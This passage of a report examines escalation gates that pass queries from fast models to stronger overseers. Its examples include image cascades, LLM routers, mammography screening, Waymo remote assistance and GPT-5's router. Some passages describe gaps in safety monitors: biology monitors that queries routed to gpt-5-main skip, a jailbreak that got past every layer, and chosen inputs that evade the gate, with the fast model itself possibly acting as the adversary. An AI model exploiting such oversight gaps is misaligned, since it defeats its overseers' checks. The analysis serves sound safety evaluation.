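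Jitkrittum and colleagues tested what happens when the mix of images changes between training and testing. They trained a small and a larger classifier on a collection with 100 categories, giving some categories 500 training images each and the others only 50. The test set had equal numbers from every category, so the categories that were rare in training were much more common in testing. They also used a small network to predict where the larger model would do better. Its advantage over plain confidence grew with the imbalance. The larger model did better on the rare categories, and the network learned to escalate them.

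That result shows how a gate can handle a shift when the useful pattern, here the rare categories, is visible in the fast model's output. The researchers also note that confidence can fail when the relation between inputs and right answers changes, but their experiment changed only the mix. They left entirely unfamiliar inputs to future work.

### When escalation falls as errors rise

The worked example assumes a constant escalation rate, but in real tests the rate can fall while errors rise. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, studied a small image classifier backed by a larger one. The gate escalated an image when the small model's confidence was below 0.7. They kept this threshold fixed as they degraded the images.

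The first tests used images damaged by blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions at fixed levels of severity. On a task with ten image categories, noise reduced the system's accuracy from 92.2% to between 38% and 58%. At the mildest level of noise, the larger model was right 84% of the time and the small one 67%, so escalation could still have helped. But the gate had become worse at choosing which images to escalate. Its improvement over random escalation was 69% of a perfect gate's on clean data, and only about 35% under noise. On a harder task with 100 categories, severe noise left both models below 10% accuracy, so a better gate could not have restored the system's accuracy.

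Gradual damage over a sequence of 30 frames had a different effect.

| | Ten categories, clean | Ten categories, gradual damage | 100 categories, clean | 100 categories, gradual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the whole system | 92.2% | 80–85% | 74.4% | 51–59% |
| Share of images escalated | 50.5% | 34–39% | 78.7% | 59–62% |

The gate escalated fewer images as the answers got worse. The answers also changed less often from one frame to the next, so an operator might well have thought the system was more stable. The experiment used small networks on tiny images, and the paper doesn't report how results varied between training runs. It still shows that a falling escalation rate is not evidence of easier queries.

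*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar loss of ranking in models that classify satellite images. Under shifts such as cloud cover and motion blur, a measure of the gap between the ranking by confidence and a perfect ranking rose from 0.038 to 0.187. Across 15 models, an average of 9.9% of test images were confident errors in which the damage had greatly changed the model's internal representation of the image. Pretraining on satellite images did not protect models from these errors. The rate was 14% for models pretrained that way and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

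### The shared-cause argument

These failures may have a common explanation. A neural network turns each input into features, which are internal measurements it learned during training because they help with its task, and calculates its answer from them. If the features miss what is unfamiliar about an input, the answer may be wrong, and a gate that uses the same features can't detect the problem, so it doesn't escalate the query.

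In symbols, let $\phi(x)$ be the features of a query $x$, and let the gate's score be some function of them, $s(x) = g(\phi(x))$. If a familiar query $x$ and an unfamiliar query $x'$ have the same features, then

$$\phi(x) = \phi(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad s(x) = s(x') \quad \text{for every choice of } g.$$

No improvement to $g$ can then separate them. The same limit applies to the fast model's confidence, because the model calculates it from the same features.

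The worry dates back to at least 2019, when *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* observed that existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs essentially relied on features from near the end of the classifier, and proposed using an early layer instead.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate cats from dogs, so the two overlapped heavily in the network's internal representation. A standard detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, separated dogs from the familiar categories with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

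This argument is weaker for larger models, which usually have richer features. To see how much those features contain, Li and colleagues used them to train a simple classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even for the largest model, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest test was more than 0.05 short of perfect, a gap that no detector using only those features could be expected to close. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse because they had no examples from which to learn which features mattered. Selecting the right features raised one detector's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but features chosen for one collection of unfamiliar images could make detection worse on another.

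Large models often contain information that an input is unfamiliar, but a gate may not read it from the right place. Labelled examples help only if they resemble later inputs, and some systems, such as driverless cars, encounter different inputs every time.

### Do detectors of unfamiliar inputs solve the problem?

Ensembles are among the better methods for ranking familiar queries, but they may miss unfamiliar ones. An ensemble measures how much its models disagree about which known category fits an input, not whether any known category fits. With enough familiar training data the models come to agree, and they may agree on unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues found this pattern with a related method that approximates a whole range of possible models. As training data increased, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a single model.

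Another approach trains the fast model to be unsure about a sample of outside images. This improved detection of most new categories, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones. An operator who used it might escalate more unfamiliar queries, but the fast model might also make more errors for the gate to catch.

The researchers also tried adding an "anything else" category. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

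A detector can learn what familiar data look like without using the fast model's features, for example by training a generative model, which learns to assign a likelihood to each input. But some generative models that described the familiar data better were worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Separating the gate from the fast model removes one shared cause of failure, but the new gate may still measure the wrong thing.

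These experiments test whether a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs, but a gate has to detect wrong answers. In the paper's language example, BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, detectors based on its uncertainty also accepted more than 95% of examples from another collection, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same kind of question, so BART may have answered many of them correctly, and escalating those would have achieved nothing.

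### Separate gates on unfamiliar tasks

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, compared gates on how well they predicted whether a small language model would answer correctly. One gate used a probe on the small model's activations, taken before it wrote an answer. Another used a separate model's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They trained both gates on general instructions, mathematics and a broad knowledge test, then tested them on other datasets.

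| AUROC | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the small model's activations | 0.687 | 0.655 |
| Separate embedding of the query | 0.595 | 0.552 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.573 | 0.548 |
| Asking the small model | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Strength of the model's top output | 0.497 | 0.493 |

The probe did best on unfamiliar tasks, losing only 0.03, even though it uses the fast model's own features. If using those features were always a fatal weakness, the probe should have done worst. The strong form of the shared-cause argument therefore looks wrong for this kind of gate.

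The result is weaker evidence about queries that are unfamiliar to the fast model itself. The unfamiliar tasks included humanities and social-science questions, which were new to the gate's training but probably not to a language model trained on a large part of the web. The probe's AUROC on those two groups was 0.578 and 0.588, much lower than its 0.739 on new mathematics problems. The signals based on the model's output were poor even on familiar tasks, so their performance had little room to fall.

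*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) examines why separately built gates fail on new tasks. Its routers chose among 11 or 13 language models instead of escalating from one to another, and were scored on accuracy minus a penalty for cost. A simple router finds the 100 training queries closest in meaning to a new one and picks the model that did best on them. This works well on familiar tasks because more than 95% of the queries it finds come from the same benchmark as the new one.

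When the researchers removed that benchmark from the training data, most of the neighbours came from a single other benchmark (78% in one test collection and 84% in the other). This other benchmark was rarely the best guide to which model would succeed. Two queries can be about the same subject and still require different abilities. The router then scored 0.6615 and 0.7529 on the two collections, no better than the 0.6618 and 0.7575 from always using the single model that did best on the training data.

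Replacing the embedding with activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, raised the scores to 0.7007 and 0.7731. The new neighbours more often shared the query's answer format, such as multiple choice, though this did not fully explain the gain. Torti and colleagues' result fits the one from Wu's group. A language model's activations seem to contain information about how to answer a query that transfers to new tasks better than information about the query's subject.

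Other separately trained routers have done worse than not routing. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two of them scored 25.0% and 22.2% on an unseen question-answering task, while the smallest model alone scored 27.5%. A third router, trained using only the outcome of the model it chose for each query, generalised much better, averaging 66.1% across three unseen tasks, compared with 64.5% for the largest model.

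Routers' performance drops less when the queries change less. *LLM Router* (2026) trained six routers on science, technology and mathematics questions and tested them on humanities and social science questions from the same benchmark. They scored 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower than the same routers trained on a full mix of subjects. Both sets of questions had the same format, so this was an easier test than a new benchmark would be.

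Confidence based on agreement between answers may also remain reliable under some shifts. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on mathematics problems in some languages and tested them in others. The shift removed the method's theoretical guarantee, but its scores remained fairly accurate, with a calibration error of 0.08 compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. This result concerns calibration, not ranking.

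### A router that almost never escalated

A poor result after a shift can also reveal a fault that was already there. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained routers to choose the cheapest of four Gemma 4 models that would answer a query well. They trained the routers on 12,000 everyday instructions and used another language model to judge the answers. The reported accuracy fell from 78.7% on everyday instructions to 39.2% on medical exam questions.

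The paper also reports that the router sent 621 hard queries to the smallest model and escalated only one query unnecessarily. Those 622 errors are the number expected from a router with 79.27% accuracy on the 3,000 instructions in the familiar test set, so they almost certainly come from the familiar queries and not the medical ones. The router was already failing to escalate hard queries, but its accuracy looked respectable because the smallest model could handle most of the instructions.

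The medical result fits this reading. The smallest model was good enough for 38.1% of the medical questions, or 39.3% of those that any of the four could answer. A router that always chose the smallest model would score almost exactly the reported 39.2%. Most of the fall in accuracy reflects a larger share of hard queries, and there is little sign that the gate had worked before and then failed.

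Garg and Sagtani attribute the router's behaviour to label imbalance. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the training instructions, so a router could reach that accuracy by always choosing it. When they replaced the query's features with random numbers, or shuffled the labels, accuracy stayed at 79.3%. When they gave the rarer choices more weight in training, accuracy fell to 41.6%, but the router correctly identified 54.8% of the queries that needed the largest model. An operator who selected a router by accuracy would have chosen one that almost never escalated.

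Their other explanation is that the router used query length as a proxy for difficulty. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) lists text length among the common ways of estimating difficulty, so the concern is reasonable in general, but the evidence for it here is weak. Length ranked highest in an analysis of which features influenced the router, but removing the length features left accuracy practically unchanged, and the router still didn't escalate. The medical questions were also about eight times as long as the instructions, so a router that rated long queries as hard should have escalated many of them.

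The experiment has other limits. It used one family of models with their reasoning mode switched off, and one of the four models tested was also the judge. A length cap cut off 57% of the medical answers. Escalation was still needed on the medical questions, because the smallest model chose the correct option 42.9% of the time and the largest 83.3%.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Whether a gate seems to keep working when the queries change also depends on what it is compared with. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines this for safety routers, which pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. The evaluation problem is similar, though these routers do not escalate by difficulty.

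Researchers often compare a router with the best single model. If they choose that model from the test results, they use information that no operator would have in advance. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much this hindsight helps the single model, using 393 harmful requests in seven categories. When they split the requests at random, hindsight lowered the single model's rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on how many models were available. When the test categories were absent from the training data, it lowered the rate by 4.5 to 11.3 points.

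When all 44 models were available and the test included new categories, the single model chosen using the training data gave harmful answers to 11.3% of requests. The router did better, at 8.2%, but much worse than a model chosen with hindsight for each test group, which gave no harmful answers.

The routers lost most of their apparent adaptability with smaller pools of models. In 82% to 91% of the pools tested, the router sent every request in the new categories to the same model an operator would have chosen using the training data, and its median advantage over that model was zero. A random split of familiar requests would have hidden this, because the router beat even the model chosen with hindsight on that split. An escalation gate can be tested in the same way by holding out whole kinds of query and comparing the gate with random escalation at the same rate, using a threshold set without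 the test answers.

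## Escalation in use: screening, driving and chatbots

Some services already use a machine to select which cases a stronger reviewer sees. Breast-cancer screening, driverless taxis and ChatGPT all do this, but they differ most in how much anyone later learns about the cases the reviewer never saw.

### A screening trial that counted misses

In Swedish breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial tested whether software could choose which scans need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final result.

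Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, software gave each scan a risk score and helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two.

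A human still read every scan in this trial. A kept query was a scan that one radiologist read with the software's help, so the results don't show what would happen if software cleared scans alone.

The gate estimates the chance of cancer, which is different from how hard the scan is to read. This works because nobody can miss a cancer that isn't there:

$$\Pr(\text{missed cancer}) = \Pr(\text{cancer}) \times \Pr(\text{miss} \mid \text{cancer}) \le \Pr(\text{cancer}).$$

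A second reading of 1,000 scans can be expected to prevent at most one miss if the true risk of cancer is 0.1%, and up to 50 if it is 5%. Escalation is weakest when the software doesn't recognise a cancer. The scan then gets a low score, so only one radiologist reads it, and the software gives that radiologist no useful help either.

The group sizes in this table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The other figures are from Gommers and colleagues.

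| | AI-supported | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, radiologists read each scan an average of 1.12 times instead of twice, so only about one scan in eight had a second reader.

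An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening failed to detect it. Counting interval cancers therefore gives a delayed measure of silent errors. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded by a small margin. The best estimate is a 12% reduction, but the 95% interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which rules out a large rise in misses but not a modest one.

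Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. It rose significantly, mostly because screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI-supported group, which had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper considers it unlikely that most of them were harmless, because they were mainly small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

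Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in the scans of 37 women (31%). The other cancers were not visible even in hindsight, so a second reader would probably not have helped. The count can also be too low, because a slow-growing cancer that radiologists miss at one screening and find at the next is not an interval cancer.

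Counting interval cancers takes years. An interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women could compare only the cancers found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives those rates as 6.1 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. The result on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last women joined the trial.

The software both chose the number of readers and helped them, so comparing the groups can't separate the two effects. Assigning too few readers could have caused some cancers to be missed, while the software's help could have led radiologists to find more. This hardly matters to a health service deciding whether to adopt the whole package, but it matters more to anyone who wants to use the trial as evidence that risk scores are good at choosing what to escalate.

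### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. The car's software is both the fast model and the gate, since it drives the car and decides when to send a question to remote staff. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026), Waymo said the software sends a request when more context might help in an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed without it. Staff reply with information or advice, usually within seconds, and the software can reject it. Most requests need no reply because the software resolves the question first.

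Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the replies. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Waymo's later testimony that the delays left some cars stationary at intersections.

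Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a figure that city officials took from Waymo's data. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that would be half of Waymo's national fleet, so it probably counted stoppages too. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

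The phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

### How an overseer becomes overloaded

A modest surge is enough to create long delays. Suppose $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute and *n* agents each take *s* minutes to handle one. If $\lambda$ is greater than $n/s$, the backlog after *t* minutes is

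$$B(t) = \left(\lambda - \frac{n}{s}\right)t.$$

In a hypothetical example, 70 agents each take 20 seconds per request, so together they can handle 210 a minute. At 180 requests a minute, they keep up. At 300 a minute, the backlog grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than four minutes for an agent.

The optimal escalation rule assumes that the decision on one query doesn't affect any other. In a queue it does, because each escalated query makes every later one wait longer. The expected benefit required for escalation should therefore rise with the length of the queue instead of staying fixed, so that during a surge the gate escalates only the queries where help adds most.

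An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard for a system that handles each car's request separately. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. His distinction is useful because dark traffic lights were a familiar problem that had suddenly become common, and each request may have been reasonable on its own.

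An operator also has to decide what happens to a query while it waits. Waymo's cars stood still, which made the overload obvious to everyone nearby. A system that uses the fast model's answer after a time limit would avoid the queue, but any wrong answers it let through would be silent errors.

Waymo's remedy reduces escalation during regional power cuts. The company can now send instructions to the whole fleet, and cars that meet dark traffic lights no longer need to contact remote staff. This is sensible if the staff nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do. Checking that would require knowing how often their replies changed a car's plan. Senator Markey asked Waymo for this figure and for the frequency of requests, but the company declined to give either, citing trade secrets. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports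 that none of the seven companies he wrote to disclosed how often their remote staff intervene.

### Mistakes at school buses

A car can also make the opposite mistake and proceed when it should have asked for help. Waymo logs and audits its remote-assistance sessions, and Tesla's letter to Markey describes random audits of help requests. These audits can reveal bad advice but not requests the car failed to make.

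Waymo's cars have made some errors of their own around school buses. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading children on an ordinary two-lane road. In October 2025, NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry after a media report that a Waymo car had not stayed stopped for a bus in Atlanta. Waymo then identified a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and believed that the cars now did better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 19 December, a camera on a bus in Austin recorded another Waymo car passing the bus as a child prepared to cross (Education Week, 2026).

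In another Austin case, the gate escalated correctly but the overseer made a mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary accident-investigation report, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus on 12 January. The software prompted remote staff to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

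This is an overseer error, the second term in the formula for total error. The car had correctly stopped before it requested help, so escalation made the outcome worse. A single case can't show how often that happens.

### ChatGPT's choice of model

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". The overseer is therefore another OpenAI model. The router's estimate is closer to a measure of what a query requires than to the fast model's chance of being wrong.

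The card's separate results for the two models give some idea of how much a poor choice between them could affect accuracy and safety. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking was right 55% of the time without web access and gpt-5-main 46%. On prompts about non-violent crime that tried to get around the models' safety training (jailbreaks), gpt-5-main gave an unsafe answer 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. These are averages over test sets, so they don't measure the router's own mistakes.

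OpenAI trains the router on several signals, including how often users switch models, which responses they prefer and measured correctness. A switch can indicate that the fast model's answer was inadequate, but only if the user noticed, and someone who believes a confident wrong answer has no reason to switch. Measured correctness could capture the errors users miss if OpenAI measures it on a representative sample of the fast model's answers.

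Usage limits protect the system from overload. Once a user reaches them, smaller versions of both models take over. The user still gets an answer, possibly a worse one, so a shortage of computing power is much less visible than a line of stopped cars. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI planned to combine the two models' abilities in one model, which would remove the separate router.

### Two-stage safety monitors

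The same card describes another gate that screens for dangerous biological content. A fast classifier first decides whether content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether it falls into a prohibited category and whether the user may see it. The monitors check users' messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

The first stage estimates only the topic, which should be easier to recognise than danger. It can send plenty of harmless biology to the second stage as long as it misses little dangerous biology. Any dangerous biology it misses is a silent error.

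OpenAI tested both stages for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and reused the results for GPT-5. Recall is the share of target cases that a monitor catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are target cases.

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult examples | Dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

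The classifier thus missed 4% of the biology in its test. The two recall figures come from different tests, so their product, 80%, may not be the share of dangerous content that the whole system catches. OpenAI filled the second test with borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the monitor's recall on ordinary dangerous requests is probably higher. The first figure covers all biology, most of it presumably harmless. Dangerous questions might be easier than average to recognise as biology, or harder if the user disguises them. Estimating recall for the whole system would require running one set of dangerous conversations through both stages.

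The monitors cover all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its mini version, the models whose biological abilities concerned OpenAI. They do not cover biology questions that the router leaves with gpt-5-main, so a routing decision meant to save computation can also determine how much oversight a query receives.

OpenAI has other ways to find misses. Automated systems and human reviewers look for accounts that break its rules, and outside testers try to defeat the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, though OpenAI expected that using it would trigger enough flags to get an account banned. Such tests don't measure how many misses occur in ordinary use.

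OpenAI later extended the design to cybersecurity. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a topic classifier followed by a reasoning monitor but gives no recall figures. In the same card, OpenAI revises its earlier judgement about biology, concluding that GPT-5 had not reached its "High" threshold for biological risk after a randomised trial found that language models gave novices little help with laboratory work. The misses in GPT-5's monitoring were therefore probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, though it still rates its later, more capable releases as High.

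The handling of flagged queries has also changed. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, sent high-risk cybersecurity traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field. This reverses the usual direction of escalation. A wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, and a real attacker gets less help. For newer models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits on access while the company reviews suspicious activity.

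### Which misses come to light

| System | Who receives escalated cases | How people discover misses |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI screening | A second radiologist | A later diagnosis, often within two years |
| Waymo's cars | Remote staff | Crashes, cameras and witnesses |
| GPT-5's router | A reasoning model | Users who notice a bad answer |
| OpenAI's biology monitors | A reasoning model | Account reviews and outside testers |

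MASAI provides the best evidence because a woman can receive a cancer diagnosis whether one radiologist read her scan or two. In an ordinary escalation log, by contrast, the gate's decision hides the outcome. The trial also had a comparison group in which two radiologists read every scan. Without that group's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the rate of 1.55 in the group screened with the gate would be hard to interpret.

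Waymo's errors can become public quickly, but only if they cause a crash or someone sees them. No randomised trial has compared cars with different rules for requesting help to measure how many errors those rules prevent. ChatGPT's errors are even harder to count. A user may never discover that an answer was wrong, and someone who obtains dangerous information has reason not to report it. OpenAI would have to look for these errors itself, for example with random checks.

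These differences also affect which mistakes operators correct. Three days after its cars blocked streets in San Francisco, Waymo announced changes that make the cars request help less often. Too little escalation is rarely so visible to the public, so complaints will tend to push operators to escalate less. The school-bus errors drew pressure to escalate more partly because Austin had put cameras on its buses.

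## Inputs chosen to look easy

The error rates so far are averages over queries that were not chosen to mislead the gate. Some services face opponents who choose misleading queries on purpose, such as spammers who keep altering images to get past content filters. A low average error rate on ordinary queries gives little protection against them, because an opponent may need only one input that the gate doesn't escalate and the fast model gets wrong.

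### Average error and worst-case error

Let $K$ be the set of inputs that the gate keeps. For each input $x$ in $K$, let $p(x)$ be its share of the kept queries in ordinary use, and let $e(x)$ be the chance that the fast model answers it wrongly. Selective risk is the average

$$e_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{x \in K} p(x)\,e(x).$$

For someone who can choose the input, the relevant figure is the maximum

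$$e_{\text{max}} = \max_{x \in K} e(x).$$

Suppose the average error rate on kept queries is 0.1%, but the gate keeps one input that the fast model always gets wrong. The maximum error rate is then 100%. Anyone who sends only that input gets a wrong answer every time, and the overseer never sees any of these errors. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an adversary can do this with any single error. Even if copies of the input make up only 1% of kept queries, the average error rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

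A low average rules out only common errors. No term in the sum is negative, so $p(x)\,e(x)$ can't exceed $e_{\text{avg}}$, and therefore

$$e(x) \le \frac{e_{\text{avg}}}{p(x)}.$$

If the fast model's average error rate on ordinary kept queries is 0.1%, an input it always gets wrong can make up at most 0.1% of those queries. The input could easily be as rare as one in ten million, and a test on 10,000 kept queries would then have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

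Errors can also concentrate without an attacker. Goldwasser's group give the example of a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019, which might miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 later made common. The same arithmetic applies if the fast model itself is the adversary.

### Learning without guessing

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a standard of learning that holds for any sequence of inputs. They call it KWIK, after the paper's title. The learner starts with a class $H$ of candidate functions, one of which gives the right answer to every input. An opponent secretly picks that function and then picks the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or outputs "I don't know", in which case it finds out the right answer. It has to meet two conditions:

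- Every answer it gives must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The chance that it ever breaks this rule must be at most $\delta$.
- The number of times it outputs "I don't know" must stay below a limit $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$, whatever inputs the opponent picks.

In an escalation scheme, "I don't know" corresponds to escalating the input to the overseer, who supplies the right answer. Without the limit on escalations, a learner could meet the accuracy condition by escalating everything. Neither condition depends on how often an input appears, so an opponent gains nothing by repeating an input.

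The simplest KWIK method works by elimination. Suppose one of 100 candidate predictors is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. For each query, the learner compares the answers of the remaining predictors. If they all agree, it gives that answer, which must be right because the perfect predictor is among them. If they disagree, it escalates and removes every predictor whose answer differs from the overseer's.

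Each escalation removes at least one predictor, since predictors that disagree can't all be right. The perfect predictor never leaves the list. After at most 99 escalations it is the only one left, and the learner never needs to escalate again. For a finite class with noise-free answers, the general limit is

$$B = |H| - 1.$$

The learner makes no mistakes at any point, even if the opponent knows exactly how it works.

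To illustrate how elimination reduces the number of questions, Li and colleagues describe a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorised the outcome for each might have to ask about all of them. But there are only 90 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so elimination needs at most 89 questions.

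Agreement is safe evidence here only because the list includes a perfect predictor. There is no such guarantee with real models. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success on coding tasks, the models usually agreed, and most of their shared predictions were wrong.

### Why the method does not extend to rich models

Elimination quickly becomes impractical as the class grows. A model with 100 on-off settings could represent up to $2^{100}$ functions, about $10^{30}$, and a neural network has far more possible settings. But counting functions gives only an upper limit, and some infinite classes are easy to learn. For example, learning a weighted sum of ten known quantities takes at most ten escalations if the overseer's answers are exact, because ten independent examples determine the weights.

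Even for that class, noise in the overseer's answers can lead to many escalations. With *d* weights and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the known limit on escalations grows roughly as $d^3/\varepsilon^4$. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about ten million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Simple elimination does worse, because one wrong answer from the overseer can permanently remove the perfect predictor.

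The ban on mistakes can also, by itself, lead to a very large number of escalations. Suppose a rule gives "yes" only when certain features, chosen from a list of *n*, are all present. A learner that can guess "no" when unsure will make at most $n + 1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ escalations. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million escalations.

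A rule with a single unknown cutoff shows why it matters who chooses the inputs. Suppose people must file an extra tax form if their income is above some amount, and the learner has learned that £30,000 is below the cutoff and £40,000 is above it. It can answer safely for incomes outside that range but has to escalate those inside it.

If incomes arrive at random from a fixed population, escalations soon become rare. Among the first *t* incomes, only the two nearest the cutoff, one on each side, could have fallen in the gap left by the others. The chance that the latest income is one of those two is at most $2/t$. Over a million queries, these chances add up to fewer than 30 expected escalations, and there are no mistakes.

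An opponent can instead pick an income inside the remaining gap every time. Each answer narrows the gap, but if incomes can be any number, the gap never closes, so the escalations continue forever. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) notes that KWIK limits can be as large as the number of possible inputs.

The assumption of a perfect candidate is also a limitation, and Li and colleagues listed learning without it as an open problem. A later version of KWIK relaxed the assumption, but the number of escalations could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear functions.

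### Inductive ambiguity as an alignment problem

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues brought KWIK into AI safety in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). Their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute begins with "inductive ambiguity identification", the problem of getting a system to detect when its training data do not settle the right answer. They consider human values too complex to write down, so an AI system would have to learn them from examples. It would then meet situations the examples leave open, where it should ask a person instead of acting on a guess.

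In an old parable, the US army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect brightness. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under clouds and request a label.

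A KWIK learner with two hypotheses, one about tank type and one about brightness, would escalate a photograph of an American tank in sunshine because the hypotheses disagree about it. If brightness were its only hypothesis, there would be no disagreement, and the learner would give the wrong answer without escalating. An ordinary neural network gives the answer of one trained function, and its confidence doesn't show which other functions would have fitted the training data equally well.

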